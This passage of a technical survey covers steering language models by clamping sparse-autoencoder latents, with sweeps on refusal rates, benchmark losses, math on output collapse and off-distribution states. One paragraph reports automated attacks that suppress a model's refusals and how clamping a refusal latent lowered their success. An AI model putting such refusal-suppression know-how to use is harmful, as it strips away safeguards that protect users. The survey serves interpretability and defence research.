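The researchers found no refusals in the exam answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than the others. Clamping a latent unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could lower accuracy even more, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The effects also varied between refusal latents. A second one, also clamped to 12, raised refusals of unsafe requests to only 79%, but GSM8K accuracy stayed at 77%.

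The same researchers ran a finer sweep on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These are the results for the better of their two latents:

| Clamp value | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
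| 4 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Between clamping strengths of 2 and 3, the model lost almost all of its ability to solve maths problems. Refusal rates alone would not have revealed this loss, since they rose only modestly for both unsafe and safe requests.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of unsafe requests by two small Qwen3 models peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at higher coefficients. The larger model refused 90% to 95% of unsafe requests at its peak, but on XSTest it also refused up to about 52% of safe ones. The sweeps on Phi-3 Mini and on this Llama latent probably stopped at strengths too low to show a similar fall.

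### Automatically chosen settings

Many users of steering tools let the tool choose the latents and strengths. Goodfire's Auto Steer, for example, takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that behaviour, and picks several latents and a strength for each. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested it with 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions, asking the models to reason in writing before they answered.

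| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unsteered | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy, behaviour requested in the prompt | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Coherence out of 5, unsteered | 4.57 | 4.95 |
| Coherence out of 5, Auto Steer | 2.24 | 3.89 |

Auto Steer lowers scores by about 18 and 12 points compared with the unsteered models. The paper's headline drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, are larger because they compare Auto Steer with prompting. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so the losses include some broken outputs as well as wrong choices.

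The averages combine requests with very different effects. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% with a request to be concise and 24.7% with a request to be educational. Requests for a style that exam answers already have, such as being diplomatic, tended to reduce accuracy less than requests for humour or emotion.

The study tested only the tool's default settings, so it can't show whether a lower strength would have kept most of the behaviour with a smaller drop in benchmark scores. The 70B model's scores may have dropped less because larger models are more robust, or because the default settings happened to be weaker for that model.

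### Accuracy loss behind normal-looking text

A clamping strength that seems harmless in short text can still reduce accuracy. Clamping Phi-3 Mini's refusal latent at 10, roughly where the text began to change, lowered MMLU accuracy by 10 points and GSM8K accuracy by 12. O'Brien and colleagues describe the steered model as coherent overall. In the Auto Steer study, coherence and accuracy were only moderately correlated across individual answers (about 0.3).

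Multiple-choice exams can also miss damage. In the Llama sweep, a clamp of 3 left MMLU accuracy at 53% but GSM8K accuracy at 7%. One likely reason is that errors add up over a long answer. If steering lowers the chance of getting each reasoning step right from 99% to 95%, a one-step answer loses 4 points, but the chance of getting ten steps in a row right falls from 90% to 60%.

Whether a benchmark detects the effect of steering can depend on how researchers apply it. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) added vectors from contrasting prompts to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering only the last token position left MMLU accuracy flat at every strength, because the model answers each question in a single step and the vector was added only once. Steering every position reduced accuracy from 80% to 36%. The paper switched to GSM8K, where steering affects every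 token the model writes. Anthropic steered every position, so its MMLU results don't have this flaw, but none of its benchmarks required a long answer. The range from −5 to 5 may be too wide for tasks that do.

Clamping can lower accuracy on short answers before it lowers accuracy on long ones. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped both of Phi-3 Mini's refusal latents to 4, MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points while GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. The same setting cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack on the model's refusals from 54% to 13%. So a weak clamp can have a large effect, at least on prompts designed to suppress the behaviour it restores, while reducing benchmark accuracy only slightly.

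## Why the output collapses at high strength

The words that a broken text repeats differ from latent to latent, and they give clues to the cause. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with two latents, had it continue the opening "She saw a", and printed the results at three strengths:

| Strength | Latent for "hair", layer 22 | Latent for "primary", layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "woman in the distance, a woman who was dressed in black clothes" | The same sentence |
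| Middle | "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" |
| High | "hair hair hair", over and over | "school school school", with an occasional "primary" or "education" |

The researchers class the sentence about the teacher as showing no effect, although it may already be a faint one.

### What the repeated words suggest

At high strength, the hair latent makes the model repeat the word that the latent promotes. Arad and colleagues identify the tokens a latent promotes with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the latent's decoder direction. The top five tokens for this latent are all forms of "hair". When they steered with a factor of 10 after the words "In my experience,", one of the latent's top tokens had a probability of about 81%. If a token is that probable at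 every position, it will make up most of the output.

The "primary" latent mainly detects a word in the input. Its top logit-lens tokens are forms of "primary", but the collapsed text consists mostly of "school". Arad and colleagues compare this to a model continuing from the word "primary". Because the intervention acts at every position, the later layers probably receive the same signal after each "school", making "school" the likely next word again. A latent for "contact" similarly produced "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". Across many latents that respond to particular input words, the generated words tended to be ones that often occur with the latent's top word.

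Clamping the Eiffel Tower latent in Llama 3.1 8B at high strength led to the output "E E E". The model's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into pieces, starting with "E". In normal text the model would follow "E" with the next piece, so the repetition suggests that even the previous token has lost most of its influence on the next one.

Collapsed output can be repetitive or incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. Some models repeated a word, as in "contentment contentment", and this text had low perplexity because each repeat is easy to predict. Others produced incoherent text with high perplexity, often mixed with words from other languages. A researcher who used perplexity alone to detect collapse would miss the repetitive kind.

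### How steering reweights the next token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve exactly to explain why the output narrows. The model has one vector $h$ for each context and a matrix that turns the vector into a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that the model has learned its training data's probabilities perfectly.

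The steering vector is the average $h$ over contexts about the concept (the set $P$) minus the average over the same number $q$ of other contexts (the set $N$). Adding $\alpha$ times this vector raises the score of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, where

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c \in P} \log p(z \mid c) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c \in N} \log p(z \mid c)$$

They call $M(z)$ the token's log-odds. A token with $M = 2$ is typically about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable after a context about the concept as after one of the others. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, steering multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales:

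$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

The rescaling makes the tokens compete. As $\alpha$ rises, a token's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha\right)$$

where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own $M$ is above this average. But the average keeps rising, because steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high $M$. It eventually overtakes every token except those with the very highest $M$. So most tokens related to the concept rise, peak and fall, while the top ones never stop rising.

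The total probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising as steering strength increases, because in this model every concept token has a positive $M$ and every other token has an $M$ of zero or less. It rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off as it approaches 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the next token can only be "the", "bridge" or "Golden", with $M$ values of 0, 2 and 3. The concept is the bridge, so the last two tokens belong to it.

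| $\alpha$ | "the" | "bridge" | "Golden" | "bridge" and "Golden" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

At $\alpha = 2$, for example, the three weights before rescaling are 0.90, $0.09 \times e^4 \approx 4.91$ and $0.01 \times e^6 \approx 4.03$. Dividing each by their sum of 9.85 gives the row in the table.

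"Bridge" starts out nine times as probable as "Golden" and peaks at a probability of about 0.52, near $\alpha = 1.7$. Above that strength, probability shifts from "Bridge" to "Golden". Raising the strength from 2 to 5 increases the concept's total probability by only 9 percentage points, because the concept is already almost certain to appear, but it removes nearly all of the variety. If the same probabilities held at every position, ten tokens in a row would all be "Golden" about 2% of the time at $\alpha = 3$ and 55% of the time at $\alpha = 5$.

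In real text the probabilities change after each token, and grammar makes a second "Golden" very unlikely straight after the first. But in this model, the token with the highest $M$ still becomes the most likely in any context once the strength is high enough. Suppose a second "Golden" has a probability of one in a billion, against 0.09 for "bridge". Each unit of strength multiplies the ratio of "Golden" to "bridge" by $e$, so "Golden" becomes more likely than "bridge" at a strength of about 18.

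In the same example, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength $\alpha$ near zero, because the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible. The increase there is half the variance of $M$ times $\alpha^2$, or about $0.2\,\alpha^2$. The exact increase is 0.002 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.36 at $\alpha = 1$, so making the strength ten times larger makes the increase more than 150 times larger. At high strengths, the error in this model grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ without leveling off.

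### The limit in a real transformer

In a real transformer the error does level off, because of normalisation. Each block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, and the model does so once more before computing the output scores. A common version is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt{D}\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \odot \gamma$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, $\gamma$ is a learned list of weights and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Doubling $x$ leaves the result unchanged, so only the direction of $x$ matters.

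Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to work out what happens at very high strength. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream $h$ at a middle layer. At the top of the stack, the stream is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later blocks add. Each of those blocks reads a normalised vector, and a block whose input has a fixed scale can only produce an output of limited size. So $R(\alpha)$ stays below some fixed length however large $\alpha$ becomes, and $h$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$ at all. Only $\alpha v$ keeps growing. The final normalisation then removes the length, leaving the direction of $v$, and the output scores approach

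$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\, W^{\top}$$

where $W$ is the output matrix. The prompt doesn't appear in this expression. If $h$ and $R$ together have a length of at most 30 and the added vector has a length of 300, the final vector lies within 6 degrees of $v$, and the prompt can affect the output only through that small remaining angle.

In the simplified model, which has no normalisation, the score gaps between tokens keep growing as the clamp gets stronger, and the top token's probability approaches 100%. With normalisation, the gaps level off at a size that depends on the direction. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens in which one token leads and all the others are tied. If its lead is 15, it gets 97% of the probability, and the output is mostly that token repeated. If its lead is 8, it gets only 3%, and sampling gives a random mixture of words. This could explain why some directions end in repetition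 and others in incoherent text, but it is an inference from the formula, and the difference in the emotion study may have other causes.

When $v$ is a latent's decoder direction, the limiting scores are also the scores the logit lens computes for that latent. At extreme strength, clamping the hair latent should therefore produce forms of "hair", and it did. Clamping the "primary" latent should produce forms of "primary", but the text was mostly "school".

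This is probably because the prompt loses its influence before the later layers do. Once the added vector is much longer than the original stream at the steered layer, every later block reads nearly the same input at every position, regardless of the prompt. The blocks still add their own contributions, which can be as long as the added vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the stream roughly doubles in length between the middle layers and the top. At such strengths, the later layers would still process the "primary" signal and predict the word that usually follows it. Only a much higher strength would outweigh their prediction too. If this is right, raising the strength further should turn "school school" into "primary primary", which would be easy to check.

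### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, maths and medicine, using 500 generated texts for each side of the contrast.

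Of the eight most probable next tokens at a strength of 200, most had peaked at a lower strength and were already falling in probability, while a few were still rising, as the theory predicts. These tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for maths.

The presence of the concept as a whole was measured by having Gemma 3 12B judge 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength. The curves of concept presence against strength were mostly S-shaped, but they were less clean for hard concepts such as lying and less consistent for Llama 2. The judge accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so these curves can stay high after the text has collapsed.

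Prediction error on a million tokens of web text rose as the clamping strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. The normalisation limit implies this levelling off, because at high strengths the output no longer depends on the text the model is reading.

The exceptions included some layers and concepts for which the most probable token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a full stop. The output then broke down into punctuation, and the measured concept probability fell. In other cases, this probability rose, dipped and rose again as strength increased. The researchers traced one such dip, for evil in Gemma 3 1B, to errors by the judge. At low strengths the model wrote loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early bump.

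Another exception, in the middle layers where people usually steer, matters more for clamping. When the final layer was steered, the tokens with the most extreme $M$ took over, but this generally didn't happen with middle layers. The theory therefore seems to describe the shape of the curves well at middle layers, but it can't be used to predict which token will take over. The theory fitted worst for early layers, where the dominant tokens often had nothing to do with the concept.

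### What carries over to clamping

The theory covers steering vectors computed as the difference between two averages, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave sparse autoencoders to future work. Much of the theory still applies to a clamp, because the derivations rely on little more than the vector having a fixed direction.

The normalisation limit also applies in full to clamping, which adds $(c - f)$ times the decoder direction $d$. As the target $c$ grows, the latent's own activation $f$ becomes negligible by comparison, and the output scores approach $\mathrm{LN}(d)\, W^{\top}$ for every prompt.

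The rise and fall of individual tokens also carries over, at least where the steered vector feeds directly into the output scores. Adding a fixed direction $d$ changes each token's score in proportion to the strength, so the exponential formula holds with $M(z)$ replaced by the amount $d$ adds to the score of token $z$.

It is less certain that the whole concept becomes more likely. In the theory, the concept's tokens must gain probability because the steering vector comes from texts about the concept. But researchers label a latent by the text that activates it, and it can promote different tokens. The "primary" latent, for example, filled the text with "school". For the Eiffel Tower latent, the concept score fell again at high strength. Under the theory, this can't happen to the target concept, but it makes sense if the dominant token was "E" and the judge didn't count a string of single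 letters as a mention of the tower.

Adding a vector does the least damage at a strength of zero, and prediction error grows roughly with the square of the strength. Clamping does the least damage when the target $c$ equals the activation $f$ that the latent would have had anyway, so the error on each token should grow roughly with $(c - f)^2$. On tokens where the latent is inactive, $f = 0$ and the two laws are the same.

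### Collapse before the limit

Normalisation eventually makes the output stop depending on the prompt, but most text breaks down well before that. With the Eiffel Tower latent, the output collapsed when the added vector was about two-thirds as long as the residual stream. The original stream still makes up most of the result at that point, so dilution of the prompt can't fully explain the collapse.

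Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether the size of the disturbance is enough to cause the damage. In Qwen3 1.7B, they compared pushing against one latent, pushing against three latents together, and pushing along random directions. They chose the coefficients so that each intervention made the residual stream vector about 1.5 times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees.

With the random directions, the model often still did the task. Of 40 tomato soup recipes written under five of them, 31 kept a normal recipe structure with tomato or olive oil. Pushing against the three latents together kept the recipe layout but sometimes filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions and 1 of 90 for the single latent. In the corresponding test on Gemma 2 2B, pushing against three latents broke 58% of answers to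 everyday requests, while random directions broke under 2%.

These three latents aren't typical. When the researchers pushed against five other groups of three latents in Qwen, none of the 360 outputs contained the codes, but 8% to 54% of each group's outputs broke down in other ways. Single latents also differ. At a coefficient of 1,000 in the same layer, a latent for metaphysical questions turned 89% of outputs into word loops or jumbled tokens, while one for humans creating art did this to about 6%.

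The exponential formula suggests that the text should collapse at a lower strength along a latent's direction than along a random one. A latent's direction can concentrate its effect on a few tokens, either directly or through the later layers, while a random direction changes the scores of most tokens a little and favours none of them strongly. However, random directions still reduced the variety of words in Qwen's outputs by about a third, the same as the single latent did.

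The layer also affects how badly the output degrades. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from English towards Chinese. In all four, strong interventions made the output more repetitive when applied at later layers, even when the model was still writing in Chinese. This may be because a vector added near the output acts almost directly on the token scores, with few layers left to adapt the result to the context.

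Limiting the disturbance helps. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescaled the steered vector to its original length, capped its component along the steering direction and added a repetition penalty. Together, these cut repetition to about a third and perplexity from about 82 to 30. The reported figures don't show how much each measure contributed. Rescaling alone would not change the next block's input, because that block normalises it anyway, but it would keep the added vector from outweighing what the later layers contribute.

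### How repetition can reinforce itself

Steered models repeat whole phrases as well as single words. With one latent at a coefficient of 500, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen model kept returning to "I ponder on the nature of". Their standard check, which flags patterns such as the same word six times in a row, found no broken outputs at this setting. But only 12 of the 96 outputs avoided repeating a five-word sequence and used a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A fixed set of token probabilities can produce "hair hair hair", but to repeat a phrase the model has to choose each word based on the ones before it, so it was still using its context at this strength.

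Repeating a sentence makes an ordinary language model more likely to repeat it again, so one repetition could turn into many. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of the sentence's words rises with almost every repetition, both when the researchers repeated the sentence by hand and when the model had fallen into the loop by itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) traces this tendency to the training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn this pattern. The tendency may also explain why repetitive collapse has low perplexity, since the unsteered model that scores the text assigns high probability to more repetition.

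Steering could start such a loop by making the first few repetitions more likely. The log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues also predicts how many examples in the prompt it takes to bring out a behaviour (a correlation of 0.97 with the measured number), and stronger steering reduces that number. If repeated words act like examples, steering could also reduce the number of repetitions it takes to start a loop. In a made-up case, a word starts at log-odds of −4, or a probability of about 2%, and each earlier appearance adds 0.5. After four appearances, its probability is 12%, and the repetition will probably stop. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds, the word starts at 27% and reaches 73% after four appearances. The model may then never leave the loop, because each repetition makes the next one more likely.

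The formula failed at larger strengths, and Bigelow and colleagues didn't study repetition or latents, so the example above uses only the form of their result.

Some evidence also suggests that a model is more likely to produce degenerate text when its context already contains it. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write an endless sea story by feeding its own output back to it. They collected sequences of ten passages with different amounts of degenerate text and let the model continue each one without intervention. A judge model rated 82% of the continuations as clean when all ten passages were clean, and 28% when all ten were degenerate. "Degenerate" also covered losing track of the story and writing like a chatbot, so the figures don't isolate the effect of repetition.

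Researchers have found parts of the model that contribute to repetition loops. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for latents that are more active on the last occurrence of a repeated token than on the first. Amplifying such a latent made normal text more repetitive, and suppressing it reduced repetition on prompts that tend to cause loops. These latents were also active during harmless repetition, so they don't seem to be specific to collapse. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that similar-looking loops can have different mechanisms. When loops arose naturally, the model's confidence was high from the first cycles, and many attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) seemed to contribute. When the prompt set up the repeating pattern, confidence started low and rose around the second cycle, and only a few heads were active.

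None of these studies tested self-reinforcement in a model with a clamped latent. Researchers could do so by letting a clamped model fall into a loop and then removing the clamp. If the loop continues, the repeated text is enough to sustain it. They could also keep the clamp on but replace the model's recent output with ordinary text. If the next word is still "hair", the clamp alone is enough to cause the repetition. If the model returns to normal sentences for a while, the collapse depends partly on the model's own earlier output.

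## In what sense a clamped state is off-distribution

Clamping a latent puts the model in an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state unlike those it reaches on ordinary text. In the strictest sense, this is true at any strength. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a vector to the residual stream almost surely gives a state that no prompt can produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so only finitely many prompts exist. These prompts produce isolated points in the continuous space of residual stream vectors, so adding a vector to one point will almost never give another. Even if a researcher chooses a vector that reproduces another prompt's state at one token, the two states differ again at the next.

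The proof covers random vectors and differences between average activations. It doesn't cover decoder directions, but the same reasoning should apply to them. The theorem doesn't distinguish a harmless clamp from a destructive one, because it applies equally to a shift of one part in a million and a shift of a hundred times the natural maximum. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones.

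### Four departures from natural states

A clamped state can differ from natural ones in at least four ways:

- The latent's activation is above its natural maximum.
- The latent is active without the other latents that usually accompany it.
- The residual stream has an unusual length or direction.
- The latent is active at every token.

Only some of these depend on clamping strength. The table shows three of them for the Eiffel Tower latent in Llama 3.1 8B, on tokens where the latent would otherwise be inactive. It assumes a residual stream of length 15 and a decoder direction perpendicular to it.

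| Strength | Above the natural maximum | Length of the stream | Rotation of the stream | Tokens with the latent active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | No | Unchanged | None | About 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.5 | No | × 1.01 | 9° | All |
| 1 | No | × 1.05 | 18° | All |
| 2 | Yes | × 1.19 | 32° | All |
| 10 | Yes | × 3.3 | 73° | All |

A clamp at or below a latent's natural maximum can still produce a very unnatural state. At a strength of 0.5, the Eiffel Tower latent has a value that it also reaches on real text, and the length of the stream hardly changes. But in a 500-token pancake recipe, the latent would normally be active on no tokens, and the clamp activates it on all 500. Latents for Paris, towers or tourism would be inactive on most of those tokens, although some of them are probably active alongside the Eiffel Tower latent on real text.

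Constant activation could matter a lot because attention in later layers combines information from many positions that all carry the same signal. *A Coin Flip Per Token* warns that the steered state can drift in length or direction as the intervention gets stronger and as it accumulates across tokens. Constant activation may also help explain why Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge instead of just mentioning it often. The clamp acted even on words that referred to the model, which would almost never activate a bridge latent in ordinary text.

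Constant activation is less unnatural for some latents than for others. Some are active on nearly half of all tokens, so holding one of these at a typical value departs much less from the model's normal activations than holding a rarely active latent on.

### Do missing companions explain the high strengths?

Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed clamp values above the natural maximum because they changed only one latent, while on real text several related latents would be active together. As a made-up example, suppose that the later layers respond to the total signal along one "bridge" direction. On real text, the bridge latent reaches its maximum activation of 5 and adds 0.6 per unit, contributing 3 to the signal. Four related latents, each with an activation of 4, add 0.3 per unit and together contribute 4.8. To produce the same total of 7.8 alone, the bridge latent would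 need an activation of 13, or 2.6 times its maximum.

By the same arithmetic, a latent that must be clamped to ten times its maximum activation would normally supply only a tenth of the signal, and the latents active alongside it would supply the rest. This is possible in a very large autoencoder that splits each concept into many narrow latents, but it is a strong assumption.

The Eiffel Tower project tried steering several latents at once. Its author found 19 latents for the tower across seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. He then searched automatically for the best strengths, first for two latents (in layers 15 and 19) and then for all eight. Fluency and instruction following improved, the concept score fell slightly, and the overall score was only marginally better than with one latent.

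The author suggests two explanations. The latents may be redundant, so that steering one already does what the others would do. The latents in layers 15 and 19 share several of their most activating passages, which supports this. Alternatively, the search may have missed the best combination of strengths. Each trial scored a single answer to a single prompt, which is a very noisy signal for tuning eight numbers at once.

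A bigger problem with treating this as a test of the companion explanation is that the project excluded the most likely companions. It kept only latents that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower and dropped those for Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general. The remaining latents mostly represent the same concept at different layers. A vector added at layer 15 is still in the residual stream at layer 19, so it may well activate the later latent anyway. The project also reported how good the answers were, but not whether each latent needed less strength when the others were active.

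A more direct test would record which latents in the same layer are active alongside the Eiffel Tower latent on the passages where it activates most strongly, then clamp the whole group to those values. If clamping the Eiffel Tower latent alone takes high strengths because the other latents are inactive, clamping the group should make the concept appear with the Eiffel Tower latent at or below its natural maximum.

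Steering vectors built from contrasting texts are a rough substitute for this test, because the average difference between texts with and without a concept includes every companion in about its natural proportion. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) compared such vectors with single decoder directions on nine topics, scoring each method at its best strength. In Gemma 2 2B, the contrast vectors did better on seven of the nine topics, with an average score of 0.22 against 0.13. In Gemma 2 9B, they did better on only four, though their average was still slightly higher (0.25 against 0.22). Including the companions may therefore help somewhat, but not reliably.

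Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give stronger evidence against the explanation in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They studied two combinations of model and task in which the model's answer should change from one option to another. In one test, they replaced the activation at a single layer with the one the model naturally has when it gives the target answer, which sets every companion at that layer to its natural value. This produced less than 2% of the shift towards the target answer that they got by also replacing the activations at all the remaining layers.

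Steering with an average difference vector was similarly ineffective at its natural size. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model, and they produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively. In these two cases, high strength was necessary even though no companions were missing from the layer. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings and didn't study autoencoder latents, so the result may not carry over to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. But it suggests another reason for high strengths. When a model processes text about a bridge, later layers keep receiving information about the bridge from other tokens, and a clamp on an unrelated prompt has to make up for the lack of that information too.

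### Artificial states with natural activations

A state can be an unnatural combination of latents even when each latent has a natural value. Giglemiani and colleagues built such states in GPT-2 small by taking the latents active in a real state and swapping each for a different latent, keeping the activation values. In one version, the new latents were about as rare as the old ones. In a more careful version, they also had similar angles to the state's most active latent.

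The researchers then pushed real states towards these artificial ones and recorded how far they had pushed when the model's final layer changed fastest. This happens at a smaller push for a real target than for a random one, so the size of the push indicates how realistic a target is.

| Target of the push | Push at the fastest change | Share of the way to the target at the fastest change |
|---|---|---|
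| Another real state | 20.6 | 52% |
| Artificial, matched for rarity and angles | 21.7 | 56% |
| Artificial, matched for rarity only | 24.8 | 57% |
| Random point with realistic statistics | 26.2 | 65% |

Most of the apparent benefit of giving artificial states realistic angles came from distance. States with matched angles looked nearly real when measured by the length of the push, which seems to support the idea that companions matter, but the states matched only for rarity were also further from the starting point. As a share of the distance, the push was almost equal for the two kinds of artificial state, and latents chosen completely at random did slightly better than either (55%).

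In the study's other test, activation plateaus were weaker around the artificial states than around real ones, and even artificial states with realistic angles had plateaus no stronger than those around random points. This result is harder to explain away. It supports the view that a clamp within the natural range can be off-distribution, though a clamp changes one latent and these experiments replaced all of them. It doesn't support the idea that a clamp needs more strength when the latents that usually accompany it are missing, because a weaker plateau should, if anything, let an effect appear at a lower strength.

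### Measuring the effect on other latents

To find out what a steering vector really does, Chalnev and colleagues measure how it changes all the other latents. They let the model write with and without the vector, and then run both sets of texts back through the model and encode them with the autoencoder. The effect is the difference between the average activations:

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

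The result is a list with one number for each latent. This was computed for every latent in a 16,384-latent autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 896 texts of 32 tokens each. The method encodes the finished text, so it shows which concepts the steered model wrote about, not the state of its residual stream during steering.

For a wedding latent, the biggest increases were in latents for wedding invitations (2.42) and weddings (2.35), with smaller increases in latents for marriage, visiting family and famous couples. So even if the latents that usually accompany the clamped one are inactive at first, they can become active once the model has written some text about the concept. This limits how long they stay inactive during a successful clamp, though they are still inactive on the first few tokens.

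Other latents mainly affect concepts other than the ones they are active on. One latent in the same autoencoder is active on month names, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. It is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The latents that rose most included ones for the number two and for the last digit of a year. The latent with by far the largest increase (4.58) has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens, so a large change isn't always informative.

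The same paper includes a control with random directions, which make the residual stream unusual without promoting a particular concept. As their strength rose, the coherence of the text, as rated by GPT-4o mini, stayed flat at first and then gradually declined. Small unnatural changes to the stream therefore do little visible harm to the text, but larger ones damage it even when the direction has no meaning. This general disturbance may be part of the reason a clamped model's output deteriorates.

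However, a steered state can be plainly off-distribution and still get a higher coherence score than a natural one. Steering with a vector based on the effects that steering vectors have in common raised coherence to 0.72 at a strength of 60, compared with 0.64 for the unsteered model. The vector also seemed to make proper nouns more frequent (at a strength of 100, almost every text contained one), and the judge may just have rated such texts higher.

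### How far steered states are from natural ones

Recent papers often describe natural states as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible states. A clamp moves the state along a straight line, which will usually leave a curved surface. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its theory on the assumption that a steered state gets further from the manifold as strength increases, and that the remaining layers then process it less reliably. This assumption is plausible, but the paper does not derive it. The theory also allows the line to pass close to natural states again at some nonzero strength.

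*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It used questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and compared moving in a straight line between two states with moving along a surface fitted to natural states. Moving along the surface produced outputs much more like the model's normal ones. If the states for the seven days form a ring, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the middle of the ring, where the model's natural states may never lie. A clamp has the same limitation because its direction stays fixed as its strength rises.

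Another approach is to repair the state after steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations. The diffusion model can then move a steered activation back towards realistic ones, with the aim of keeping the text fluent.

According to *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), a model's natural states sit in separate "basins", and successive layers pull a slightly disturbed state back into its basin. The paper suggests that steering works by moving the state from one basin to another. If so, a moderately clamped state could be off-distribution at the clamped layer and look natural again a few layers later. Measuring it only at the clamped layer would then exaggerate how unusual the model's computation is.

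### Is a strong effect a larger version of a natural one?

If a latent's effect grew in proportion to its activation, results from clamping it at ten times its maximum would also describe its normal role. Guo and colleagues tested this kind of proportionality in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts with short correct answers, such as the capital of a country or the sum of two numbers, and measured the output $F$ as the standardised log-probability of the correct answer.

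They compare two quantities. The first is the slope of $F$ along the latent's decoder direction $d$ when nothing has been added, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\,d \cdot \nabla F\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a local estimate of the latent's effect, not a steering coefficient. The other quantity is what happens when they actually add and subtract a push of length $\varepsilon$:

$$T = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(+\varepsilon) - F(-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}\right]$$

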